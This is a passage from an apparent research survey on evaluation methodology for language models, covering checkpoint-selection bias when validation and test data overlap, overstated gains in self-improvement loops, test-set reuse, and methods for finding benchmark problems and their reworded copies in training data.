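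When a model trains on some of a benchmark's questions, the effect on the score likewise depends on what share of the benchmark they make up. Chen and colleagues used a separate set of 800 SuperGPQA questions, about 3% of that benchmark, to steer the question-writing model. INFUSER scored 41.9% on those 800 and 39.2% on the other 9,038 science questions. Even if the whole gap came from exposure to the 800 questions, it would add less than 0.1 pp to the SuperGPQA score. For comparison, a model they trained directly on the 800 scored 86.5% on them and 38.4% on the other 9,038, a gap that would add about 1.5 pp.

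### Does a shared validation set bias every method equally?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap as a limitation but give two reasons for thinking it matters little. One is that the validation set is small compared with the full suite. Its 2,000 questions are about 4% of the roughly 47,000 in the benchmarks they come from. But the bias on each benchmark depends on the share of its questions that are in the validation set, and the paper's category averages weight benchmarks equally. In the mathematics and physics average, the validation set covers about 69% of the weight.

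The other reason is that every method uses the same validation set, so "any selection bias applies uniformly". If two methods' scores are both 0.9 pp too high, the difference between them is still correct. This defence is reasonable for comparing similar training runs, but it fails for several of the paper's comparisons.

When the validation set overlaps with a benchmark, checkpoint selection inflates the trained model's gain over the base model. The base model is a single candidate, so selection hasn't raised its score, and the whole bias in the trained model's score counts as improvement. Averaging over three seeds doesn't remove this bias, because Chen and colleagues chose a checkpoint separately in each run. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* instead chooses a training step with one seed and trains two more seeds to the same step. Even if its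 validation set had overlapped with its benchmarks, a lucky choice of step could have raised only the first seed's score.

The trained methods also had different numbers of candidates. Chen and colleagues took the best checkpoint from R-Zero's five iterations. They trained AZR for 500 steps with a checkpoint every five steps, which gives 100 candidates. With equal noise, selection would inflate the validation score by about 0.6 pp for R-Zero's five candidates, 0.9 pp for INFUSER's 20 and 1.2 pp for AZR's 100. On a fully included benchmark, selection thus favours INFUSER over R-Zero by about 0.3 pp, and AZR over INFUSER by about the same amount. Fresh answers would reduce both differences to less than 0.1 pp. The biases are uneven but small, so the comparison is roughly fair.

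Differences in noise can matter more. If two methods have the same true accuracy and 20 candidates each, but one has twice as much noise from checkpoint to checkpoint, its bias will be twice as large. If the biases were 1.5 and 3 pp, the noisier method would appear to lead by 1.5 pp under the same selection rule.

Selecting the best checkpoint can raise some methods' scores more than others', as measurements from robotics show. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) tests learned controllers for a simulated household robot, with about 20 checkpoints per run and 100 attempts per checkpoint. Taking each run's best checkpoint instead of the mean of the last five raised one method's success rate by 5.5 points and another's by 13.6. Part of the 13.6-point difference reflects a real decline late in training. On one task, closing a dishwasher, that method's runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%. The published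 scores use the mean of the last five checkpoints, a rule fixed in advance.

The defence does not cover scores copied from other papers, because those results did not go through the same validation set. Two of the methods in INFUSER's main comparison, R-Few and SPICE, had no public training code, so Chen and colleagues copied their published results and advise caution in reading them. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), a paper on learning control from recorded data, has a similar problem, since it could not reconstruct the selection rule for an earlier method called FAC. *ReBRAC-v2* uses the final checkpoint for its own method, so choosing the best checkpoint does not inflate its scores. If FAC's scores did come from picked checkpoints, the new method's true lead would be larger than the reported 12.8 points.

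Using the same selection rule for every method still has an advantage, even if it doesn't equalize the bias. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on training models to work in a computer terminal, points out that a method that deteriorates late in training can still be judged by an earlier checkpoint. Comparing only final checkpoints would penalize such a method, perhaps only because it was trained too long.

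Two other designs come closer to equal treatment. *AIPO* (2026) holds out part of its training data and uses it to select a checkpoint for every reinforcement-learning method, at the same ten-step intervals. The test benchmarks play no part in the choice, so checkpoint selection doesn't bias any method's score. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) compares all its training variants at one shared step, the latest at which each has enough answers to score. Each variant therefore has only one candidate checkpoint, and the rule for choosing the step doesn't use accuracy.

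### Other papers that select on the benchmarks they report

Nguyen and colleagues describe searching through all saved checkpoints as a common way to choose one, and note that it requires access to the test tasks. It is hard to know how common this is for mathematics benchmarks, because a survey of stated selection rules misses every paper that doesn't state one. Readers can at least estimate the bias when a paper does state its rule.

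Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over their six benchmarks. They saved one every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps, so a full run has 100 candidates. Here the entire reported suite is the validation set, with each benchmark given equal weight. The rule for partial overlap needs a change, because a problem on a small benchmark now counts for more than one on a large benchmark. If σ_b is the noise in the score on benchmark b that can affect the choice, and noise is independent between benchmarks, then

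bias on benchmark b = e(K) × σ_b² / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆²),

where e(K) is the expected maximum for K candidates. The noisiest benchmarks have the most influence on which checkpoint wins, so they also take on most of the bias.

Wang and colleagues reduced the noise on the small contests by averaging over eight answers per problem. Under the same assumptions about correlation and sampling, the six-benchmark average would be about 1.0 pp too high if 20 checkpoints were nearly equal, and 1.4 pp if all 100 were. In the 20-checkpoint case, the bias would be about 2 pp on AMC 2023 but only 0.4 pp on MATH-500.

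The overlap hardly affects the paper's main finding, that training on one problem raised the average from 17.6% to 35.7%. It makes smaller differences less reliable, such as those between training on one problem, two problems (36.6%) and 1,209 problems (35.9%). All three runs used the same selection rule, so their expected biases should be similar, but the amount that luck added to each selected checkpoint's score can easily differ by more than these gaps. The results support the claim that one or two problems did about as well as 1,209, but they can't show which did best.

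In two of their analyses, Wang and colleagues instead report the best MATH-500 score and the best AIME 2024 score separately, so the two may come from different checkpoints. For each of nine sets of training problems, they also list the best score on each of the six benchmarks separately, and describe these scores as estimates of an upper limit. The average of the six scores is 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than the best single checkpoint's average. Some of the difference may be real, since one checkpoint can be better at the AIME and another at MATH-500, but no single checkpoint achieved the higher average.

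Equal weighting has a stronger effect in *Where Groups Split* (2026), a paper on choosing problems for reinforcement learning. It defines "best accuracy" as the highest score among the last five checkpoints, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, with one greedy answer per problem. Suppose five equally good checkpoints have a true accuracy of 30% on each AIME and 80% on MATH-500, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The selected checkpoint's average would then be about 2.1 pp too high, with a bias of 3.0 pp on each AIME and only 0.1 pp on MATH-500. The selection would depend almost entirely on the 60 AIME problems, despite the 500 problems in MATH-500. The paper also reports the mean accuracy over all checkpoints, which has no selection bias because no checkpoint is selected.

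A plot of the whole run provides a similar check. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives best-checkpoint scores in its main comparison on eight mathematics benchmarks, but also shows that its method leads the standard one throughout training. A lead that lasts the whole run can't come from picking a lucky checkpoint, though it could still partly depend on the choice of problems.

Researchers who have already chosen a checkpoint using the same data they report results on can measure how much that choice raised the score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which trains models to describe their own hidden behaviours, used the same 100 prompts to choose checkpoints and to report results. To check for inflation, it split the prompts randomly in half, chose among eight checkpoints on one half and scored the winner on the other, and repeated this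 200 times. In six of seven settings, the checkpoint that won most often was the one in the main results. In the seventh, step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits, but the paper reports step 25 because the self-descriptions at that step were broader.

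## How large checkpoint selection effects are in real training runs

Chang and colleagues applied the same kind of split-half check to ordinary fine-tuning runs, in the most direct measurement of selection bias among checkpoints. They used 75 supervised fine-tuning runs in 24 configurations, each a combination of model, task and training settings, usually with three random seeds. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested 45 runs on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, 15 on MATH-500 and 15 on a group of eight commonsense tasks. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run.

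In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. Some of that spread is noise, so it overstates the gain from choosing a checkpoint well. To find out how much was noise, Chang and colleagues split the test problems at random into two halves. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, then compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They did this for 200 random splits per run, using each half in turn to pick the checkpoint. Each half had 250 problems for MATH-500, about 660 for GSM8K and 2,000 for the commonsense tasks.

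The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on the half of the items used for selection, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34). The difference of 1.29 points (interval 1.01 to 1.59) is the same-item optimism, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

A whole benchmark has twice as many problems as a half, so its bias should be smaller, about 0.9 pp instead of 1.29 pp. On the full test sets, the best-scoring checkpoint was 0.97 pp ahead of the last one, about what a 0.9 pp bias and a very small real gain would produce. The formula for equally good checkpoints predicts about 1.3 pp on the half-sets, close to the measured optimism, with a correlation of 0.8 and assumed accuracies of 75% on GSM8K, 45% on MATH-500 and 80% on the commonsense tasks.

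A selection rule can be biased even if it never uses the correct answers. Chang and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer across the run's checkpoints. This rule needs only the questions, but it still had a same-item optimism of 0.31 pp.

### Selecting on separate validation data

Choosing a checkpoint on separate problems removes the bias from the reported score but doesn't guarantee a better model. In a second analysis, of 81 runs, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints using about 300 validation examples per task and tested them on the benchmarks. They compared choosing by accuracy on the validation problems, by agreement between checkpoints, and by validation loss, a common default that measures how improbable the reference solutions are under the model, token by token.

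| Selection rule | Gain over validation loss | Gain over last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | +0.74 pp (0.38 to 1.14) | −0.01 pp (−0.27 to +0.24) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.90 pp (0.50 to 1.33) | +0.14 pp (−0.05 to +0.32) |

Both rules clearly beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. In the original 75 runs, the checkpoints selected by validation loss were on average 0.76 pp worse than the last one. A paper that compared its selection rule only with validation loss could therefore report a gain of almost a percentage point even if the rule were no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

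Chang and colleagues consider the comparison with the last checkpoint inconclusive, not proof that the two are equal. Still, the interval for validation accuracy makes an average gain of more than about a quarter of a point unlikely in runs like these. The effect also varied between configurations, with selection by validation accuracy helping in nine of 19 mathematical configurations and hurting in ten.

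Checkpoint selection worked less well with small validation sets. In the 60 mathematical runs with complete records, choosing on 32 examples gave a checkpoint 0.31 pp worse than the last one, though the interval just includes zero. The deficit shrank to 0.17 pp with 128 examples and disappeared with the full set of 305 to 313. Going from 32 examples to the full set improved test accuracy by 0.32 pp (0.10 to 0.56). Chang and colleagues then built a larger set of 1,024 GSM8K problems for 12 of the runs. The estimated gain over the last checkpoint rose to 0.35 pp, but the interval runs from −0.36 to +1.34, so the true gain could easily be zero.

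### Do the results carry over to reinforcement learning?

All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning, with a learning rate that fell steadily towards zero. The last steps of such a run barely change the weights, so its late checkpoints should perform about equally well, and the last one is a sensible default. In an RLVR run, the weights may still be changing substantially at the end. If accuracy collapses late in the run, the last checkpoint could be many points worse than an earlier one, and choosing on validation data would bring a large real gain. The split-half result is not evidence against selection in that case. The bias from selecting among nearly tied checkpoints should still apply to RLVR runs, because it comes from noisy scores and doesn't depend on the training method.

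Nguyen and colleagues provide some direct evidence from reinforcement learning. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems, using three seeds for each combination. Each of the 27 runs lasted 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues compared five ways of choosing one:

- the average reward in the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint,
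- the average reward on separate validation problems,
- keeping the last checkpoint,
- the average reward on the few percent of recent training questions with the highest rewards, and
- their own method, which averages the reward on the few percent of recent training questions where the model was least certain of its answers.

None of these scores is computed from the test benchmarks, so selection and testing are separate in principle. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over the three models and three training sets.

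| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 38.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| Validation reward | 38.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| Highest-reward questions | 38.1% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| Least certain questions | 39.1% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 23.1% |

Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation data again did no better overall than using the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint scored 0.6 points higher on MATH-500 and about half a point lower on each of the other three benchmarks. One possible reason is that the validation problems resembled the training problems, which were at grade-school level in two of the three training sets. A checkpoint that is slightly better at easy word problems may not be better at olympiad problems.

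The method based on uncertain questions did best overall, but its lead is less certain than it looks in the table. For each model and training set, Nguyen and colleagues set the percentage of questions counted as uncertain to the value that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500. Each percentage leads the method to select a checkpoint, so they were in effect choosing among those checkpoints by MATH-500 score, which makes the method's MATH-500 result partly a validation score. On the other three benchmarks, nearly all of its lead over the last checkpoint comes from AMC 2023, the smallest of them. The method is 0.4 points ahead on OlympiadBench and level on Minerva Math.

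The study compares selection rules and doesn't measure same-item optimism. Its models are tiny and its runs are fairly short, so its results can't establish how often larger RLVR runs collapse.

The evidence of late decline is better for training that runs in rounds, where a model writes problems, learns from them and passes its new weights to the next round. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, the R-Zero method reached its highest average mathematics score in round eight of ten and then slipped. The paper tests a safeguard that accepts a round's update only if the new model beats the old one on fresh questions. Across three training systems, the safeguard cut the share of accepted updates that were harmful from 47–77% to 13–16%.

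The safeguard also improved the final model. In tests of the paper's full training method on a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the check lowered the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 31.8% to 29.8%. That 2-point loss is much larger than anything Chang and colleagues found for selection on separate data. However, a bad update accepted in round three affects every later round, whereas a poor choice of checkpoint at the end of a run affects only the model the researcher keeps.

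### Self-improvement loops, where the bias is much larger

Hu and Tang studied loops that change a model's instructions but not its weights. Each loop ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and then wrote four new versions of the instructions. Under the simplest rule, the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. The tasks were solving GSM8K problems, classifying questions by the type of answer they ask for, and classifying bank customers' messages. Hu and Tang also held out 600 problems per task from selection and compared each loop's own estimate of its gain with its gain on those problems. The table shows the averages after 19 rounds.

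| Problems in selection set | Gain reported by the loop | Gain on unseen problems | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.0 points | 6.2 points | 10.8 points |
| 64 | 15.7 points | 9.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 256 | 16.0 points | 14.2 points | 1.8 points |

The reported gains are almost the same in all three rows, so someone who saw only the loops' own scores couldn't tell which loops had really improved. The rows are not perfectly matched, because the first two combine 151 runs each, some with stricter rules for accepting a change, while the third has 55 runs that all used the simplest rule. But the overstatement also fell steeply as the set grew when Hu and Tang compared only runs with the simplest rule.

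The bias is larger mainly because the selection set is small. With 16 problems, each one is worth more than six points, and a score at 50% accuracy has a standard error of 12.5 points. With 256 problems, a loop overstates its score by 1.8 points, close to the 1.29 points that Chang and colleagues found with 250 to 2,000 problems.

The loops also produced more candidates that could score well by luck: 76 (four versions in each of 19 rounds), compared with 10 to 31 in the fine-tuning runs. They reused the same problems every round, so a version that won by luck became the starting point for the next. In runs with 16 problems and the simplest rule, the current instruction's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten. A training run can accumulate bias in this way if the researcher keeps adjusting the training in response to the same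 benchmark, but not if they choose a checkpoint only once, at the end.

The bias can produce apparent gains when there is no real improvement. Hu and Tang started some loops from an instruction that already worked well, which left little room to improve. With 16 selection problems, the reported gains were 14.8 points on question sorting and 11.7 on bank messages, but the changes on unseen problems were −1.5 and +0.2. They found the same pattern on GSM8K with GEPA, a published prompt optimizer. Its score on 16 validation problems rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy on unseen problems fell by 0.9.

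Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and the current instruction on just 64 problems that the loop had never used. For loops with 16 selection problems, this reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so 64 problems are enough to correct a gross exaggeration but too few to confirm an improvement of two or three points.

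These loops choose instructions, and most of their tasks are not mathematics, so the figures don't apply directly to checkpoints. They are still a warning about the AIME, which has 30 problems and so falls between the two smaller selection sets in size.

### Why years of reuse did little harm to large benchmarks

Older evidence from image recognition seems to point the other way. By 2019, researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new images. But each point of improvement on an old test set came with more than one point on the new one, so later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones.

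If test-set reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because researchers had more time to adapt them to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Models that ranked high on the old test also tended to rank high on the new one.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a broader test because it splits each competition's test data in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, and their scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Overfitting to the public part would have made public scores higher than private ones.

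Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of such overfitting. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, and the two scores matched well in nearly all of them. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, its possible effect was typically under one percentage point. There may still have been some overfitting, since the gaps between the two scores were larger than random splitting alone would explain, especially among the top submissions.

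The exceptions are more relevant to mathematics benchmarks. One of the few competitions with a substantial gap had only 90 items in its public test set. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the set was effectively much smaller. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also shows some with wide gaps between public and private scores, though it chose them for having the widest.

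Most of the difference between these results and those of Hu and Tang comes from test set size. The four accuracy competitions with the most submissions had between 3,171 and 530,455 public test items, and ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. The table shows the expected bias from choosing the best of 20 equally good candidates on test sets of different sizes, for an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.8.

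| Test set | Items | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| One AIME | 30 | 6.1 pp |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.5 pp |
| Smallest public set among the four Kaggle competitions | 3,171 | 0.6 pp |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.15 pp |

Similarity between models also reduces selection bias, as Mania and colleagues showed for ImageNet, though they left open whether models are as similar on other kinds of task. Checkpoints of one training run are probably more alike than different image classifiers, but this can't make up for a test set that is 100 times smaller. The correlation between checkpoints would have to be about 0.998 for the expected bias on MATH-500 to be as small as the table's figure for ImageNet. At 80% accuracy, two checkpoints would then disagree on fewer than one of the 500 problems on average, which is less disagreement than random sampling of answers alone causes.

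Even a small private test set can be reused heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a visual puzzle contest. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Special leaderboard rules may not prevent overfitting. The Ladder, for example, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in this rule that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

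The ImageNet and Kaggle findings also concern comparisons among models of widely varying quality. A ranking holds on a new test set when the gaps between models are much larger than the noise, as they were over years of progress in image recognition. Checkpoints late in a run may differ by a fraction of a point, and then their ranking is mostly noise. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, the checkpoint with the highest score on one half of the problems scored hardly better than the last checkpoint when both were tested on the other half. The ranking of two training methods is also mostly noise when their MATH-500 scores are a point apart. On a 30-problem AIME, even a gap of several points can be luck, and differences between training seeds add further noise.

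## Finding benchmark problems in training data

Researchers who can read a model's training data can search it for benchmark problems, usually starting with fast text matching and ending with a person reading the matches. No single check is enough, because text matching misses reworded problems and flags some unrelated ones, while the methods that find reworded problems are slower and depend on a language model's judgement.

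### Normalizing the text

Copies of the same problem often differ in formatting. A half may appear as \frac{1}{2} in one dataset, \dfrac12 in another and 1/2 in a third. Researchers therefore convert all problems to lower-case letters, single spaces and one notation for fractions before comparing them. They also remove formatting marks, such as the dollar signs that enclose formulas in many datasets, and any instructions added to the problem. Removing too much creates false matches. For example, deleting all symbols makes m + n and m − n identical.

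### Searching for shared n-grams

The search that needs the least compute looks for n-grams that appear in both a benchmark problem and a training text. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3, and Meta used 8-grams in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For GPT-4, OpenAI drew three random 50-character strings from each test question and counted a match if any of them appeared in a training example. *SciLitLLM* (2024), a paper on adapting models to scientific literature, adopted the GPT-4 method.

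One shared 13-gram is weak evidence of copying in competition mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers, so when a problem's solution is a fraction, the problem usually asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator. Many problems therefore contain the phrase "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers", which at nine words is enough for an 8-gram match. A typical ending is "is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n." This is exactly 13 words if m/n and m+n count as one word each. Problems about dice and the area of a triangle can both end this way, and a 13-gram check would flag one as a copy of the other. The ending is also 54 characters long without spaces and symbols, so a 50-character match could come entirely from it.

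A better rule is based on how much of the problem the two texts share. For Llama 3, Meta flagged a test item when the proportion of its tokens in 8-grams that also appeared in the training data passed a threshold. In a 60-word problem, the 13-word ending makes up only 22% of the text, while an exact copy would match completely. The threshold still matters. On MATH, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* found that low thresholds flagged many problems, but the model did no better on them than on the rest. Either matches on stock phrases or real copies that the model hadn't learned from would produce that result.

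N-gram checks also miss real copies. Suppose someone changes two numbers in a 30-word problem, at the 10th and 20th words. The two versions have 28 words in common, but the longest run they share is ten words, so a 13-gram check misses the copy. An 8-gram check would catch it, but it would also produce more false matches.

### Searching for near-copies

Comparing whole problems catches small edits more reliably. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, a paper that introduces a large dataset for RLVR, flagged a training problem if its normalized indel similarity to a MATH-500 problem was above 90%. This measure counts the characters that one would have to delete and insert to turn one text into the other:

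similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / (combined length of both texts).

The question "What is the greatest common factor of 32 and 48?" and the same question about 75 and 90 each have 48 characters. Changing one into the other takes four deletions and four insertions, so their similarity is 1 − 8/96, or 92%. The check flags the pair even though the answers are 16 and 15. Researchers have to decide whether a problem with new numbers counts as a leak, since it lets the model practise the method without revealing the benchmark answer.

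Extra text around a problem lowers the similarity, even if the problem is an exact copy. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* prints training prompts in which about 240 characters of instructions surround each problem from DAPO-Math-17k, a popular RLVR dataset. A 200-character benchmark problem inside those instructions would be about 63% similar to the original, far below the threshold. Removing such instructions before comparing the texts avoids missing these copies.

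Comparing every pair of texts this way is slow for large collections. A faster method, MinHash, estimates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct n-grams two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. A common threshold is 0.8, which can be too strict for short problems. For example, a 30-word problem contains 26 five-word n-grams. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 21 of 31 distinct n-grams. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.68, and the check misses the copy.

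### Searching for semantic duplicates

Finding a thoroughly reworded or translated problem requires comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Researchers use it to find the most likely matches, then ask a language model to judge whether the two texts in each pair state the same problem.

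He et al. applied this method to 2.9 million raw questions. For each one, they retrieved the five most similar benchmark problems and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to check whether each was the same question or a paraphrase. They discarded the raw question if the model classified any of the five as a match.

Their published examples suggest that the judge accepted matches too readily. One raw question asks how many routes cross a 20-by-20 grid. The judge matched it to an AIME 2024 problem about paths on an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times. Both problems involve counting paths, but the standard formula that answers the first doesn't solve the second. This kind of error does little harm when cleaning a dataset, because a few thousand harmless questions are a small fraction of 2.9 million.

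False matches cause more trouble when researchers count leaked benchmark problems, because one match is enough to mark a problem as leaked. Suppose a benchmark problem has no copy in the training data, and the judge compares it with 1,000 training questions, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false match each time. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Reading the matches

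Every automatic check produces false matches, so someone has to read at least a sample of what it flags. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with their own written reflections, used training data from the open dataset OpenThoughts-3. Liu and colleagues checked this data for runs of eight tokens shared with seven benchmarks. The check flagged three MATH-500 problems and none from the other six benchmarks. When they read the three matches, they found only common mathematical phrases, such as "find the value of x such that".

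Liu and colleagues also recalculated the score without the three problems, and it fell from 81.2% to 81.0%. We can't infer much about contamination from this drop, because removing three of 500 problems could hardly have changed the score more, even if all three had really leaked.

A search that finds nothing also needs checking. Liu and colleagues report no 8-gram matches between OpenThoughts-3 and AIME 2024. But several AIME 2024 problems contain the stock phrase about relatively prime integers, so a single older AIME problem with the same wording in the dataset should have triggered a match. The dataset may contain no such problem, or differences in formatting may have hidden the matches. Researchers can test their search by adding exact and reworded copies of a few benchmark problems to the data and seeing which ones it finds.

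If a model's score barely changes when developers remove the flagged questions, this suggests that contamination is harmless only if the remaining questions are clean. If the training data contains reworded copies of them that the check missed, leaks may have inflated both scores by similar amounts. Developers often cite stable scores as evidence that contamination is harmless. *SciLitLLM* cites GPT-4's results on an American history exam, where OpenAI flagged 73% of the questions but the score on the rest was about the same.

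### What audits of mathematics data found

He and colleagues built their pool only from the training portions of existing open datasets and avoided known test material. Even so, their embedding search matched 383 of the MATH-500 problems (76.6%) to something in the pool. The figure was 90% for both AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, 35.7% for Minerva Math and 33.6% for OlympiadBench. Some of these matches are probably only related problems, like the two about grid paths, so the share that leaked is likely lower.

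He et al. also ran the 90% similarity check on six finished RLVR datasets: DAPO-Math-17k, ORZ-129K, Open-R1, Open-RS, the DeepScaleR training set and their own DeepMath-103K. Most contained near-copies of MATH-500 problems. DeepMath-103K did not, which is unsurprising because it had already passed the stricter search for reworded problems. They note that many of these datasets share sources, so one leaked problem can end up in several of them.

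### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Few developers publish enough training data for outsiders to search. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo 3 models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched this data for semantic duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python programming tasks), CodeForces (harder programming-contest problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning questions about short stories).

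Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. This took two days on eight high-end processors. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of training texts, up to 100 from each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each candidate duplicated the problem, and a stronger one checked the candidates it flagged. They counted a training text as a duplicate if it posed the same task, posed a more general task that includes it, or supplied the key idea for a solution.

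They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so checking that match alone would have missed many of them. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. The judge identified at least 96% of equivalent or exact pairs but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task included the other. It also marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

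Spiesberger and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches inflate the CodeForces figure. With 500 pairs per problem and independent errors, a false-match rate of just under 0.3% after both checks would be enough for about three quarters of problems to be flagged even if none had a duplicate. False matches are much less of a concern for the MBPP result, because the judge accepted about 40% of the candidate pairs.

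Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how many of their confirmed duplicate pairs the usual filters would remove.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 0.8, plus 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

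These filters would probably work better on mathematics, because contest problems often circulate word for word, while a simple programming task can naturally be worded in many ways. Still, passing an n-gram check is almost no evidence that the data is free of reworded copies.

### Does a semantic duplicate raise the score?

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on copies of half of each benchmark, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original problems in both halves and on a control, a different benchmark in a similar field. A gain on the unseen half but not on the control would mean that the model had improved at that benchmark but not at the wider skill. The table gives accuracy in percent.

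| Training copies | Before | Half with copies | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

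The clearest case is MuSR, where accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves while the control stayed flat. Training on the closest non-duplicate texts barely changed the score, so similar topics alone don't explain the gain. However, the control was a set of detective puzzles on which the model scored close to random guessing, so it might not have shown a modest improvement in general reasoning.

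Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and training on a version that also shuffled and substituted details lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the copied problems, while semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves. The semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on the control, a different set of Python tasks called HumanEval, by 11.7 points. So the model may have become better at Python in general, which would be a real improvement.

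These runs used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain. In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed MuSR duplicates into 10,000 ordinary training examples, with four duplicates for each of 125 problems. They based this rate on their estimate that about four in 10,000 Olmo 3 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates.

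The evidence is weakest for Olmo 3, which showed no difference on the unseen half after five passes. Part of its later 11.4-point lead came from a drop in the model trained without duplicates, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models provide stronger evidence, with clear differences after five passes. But ten passes over a small dataset may not reflect what happens when a model sees a duplicate once or twice among trillions of tokens.

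*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found a narrower effect in mathematics. The researchers trained models from scratch on web text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems. The copies raised scores on the original problems, but when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to the level of models that had never seen the originals. This held at every model size and number of copies.

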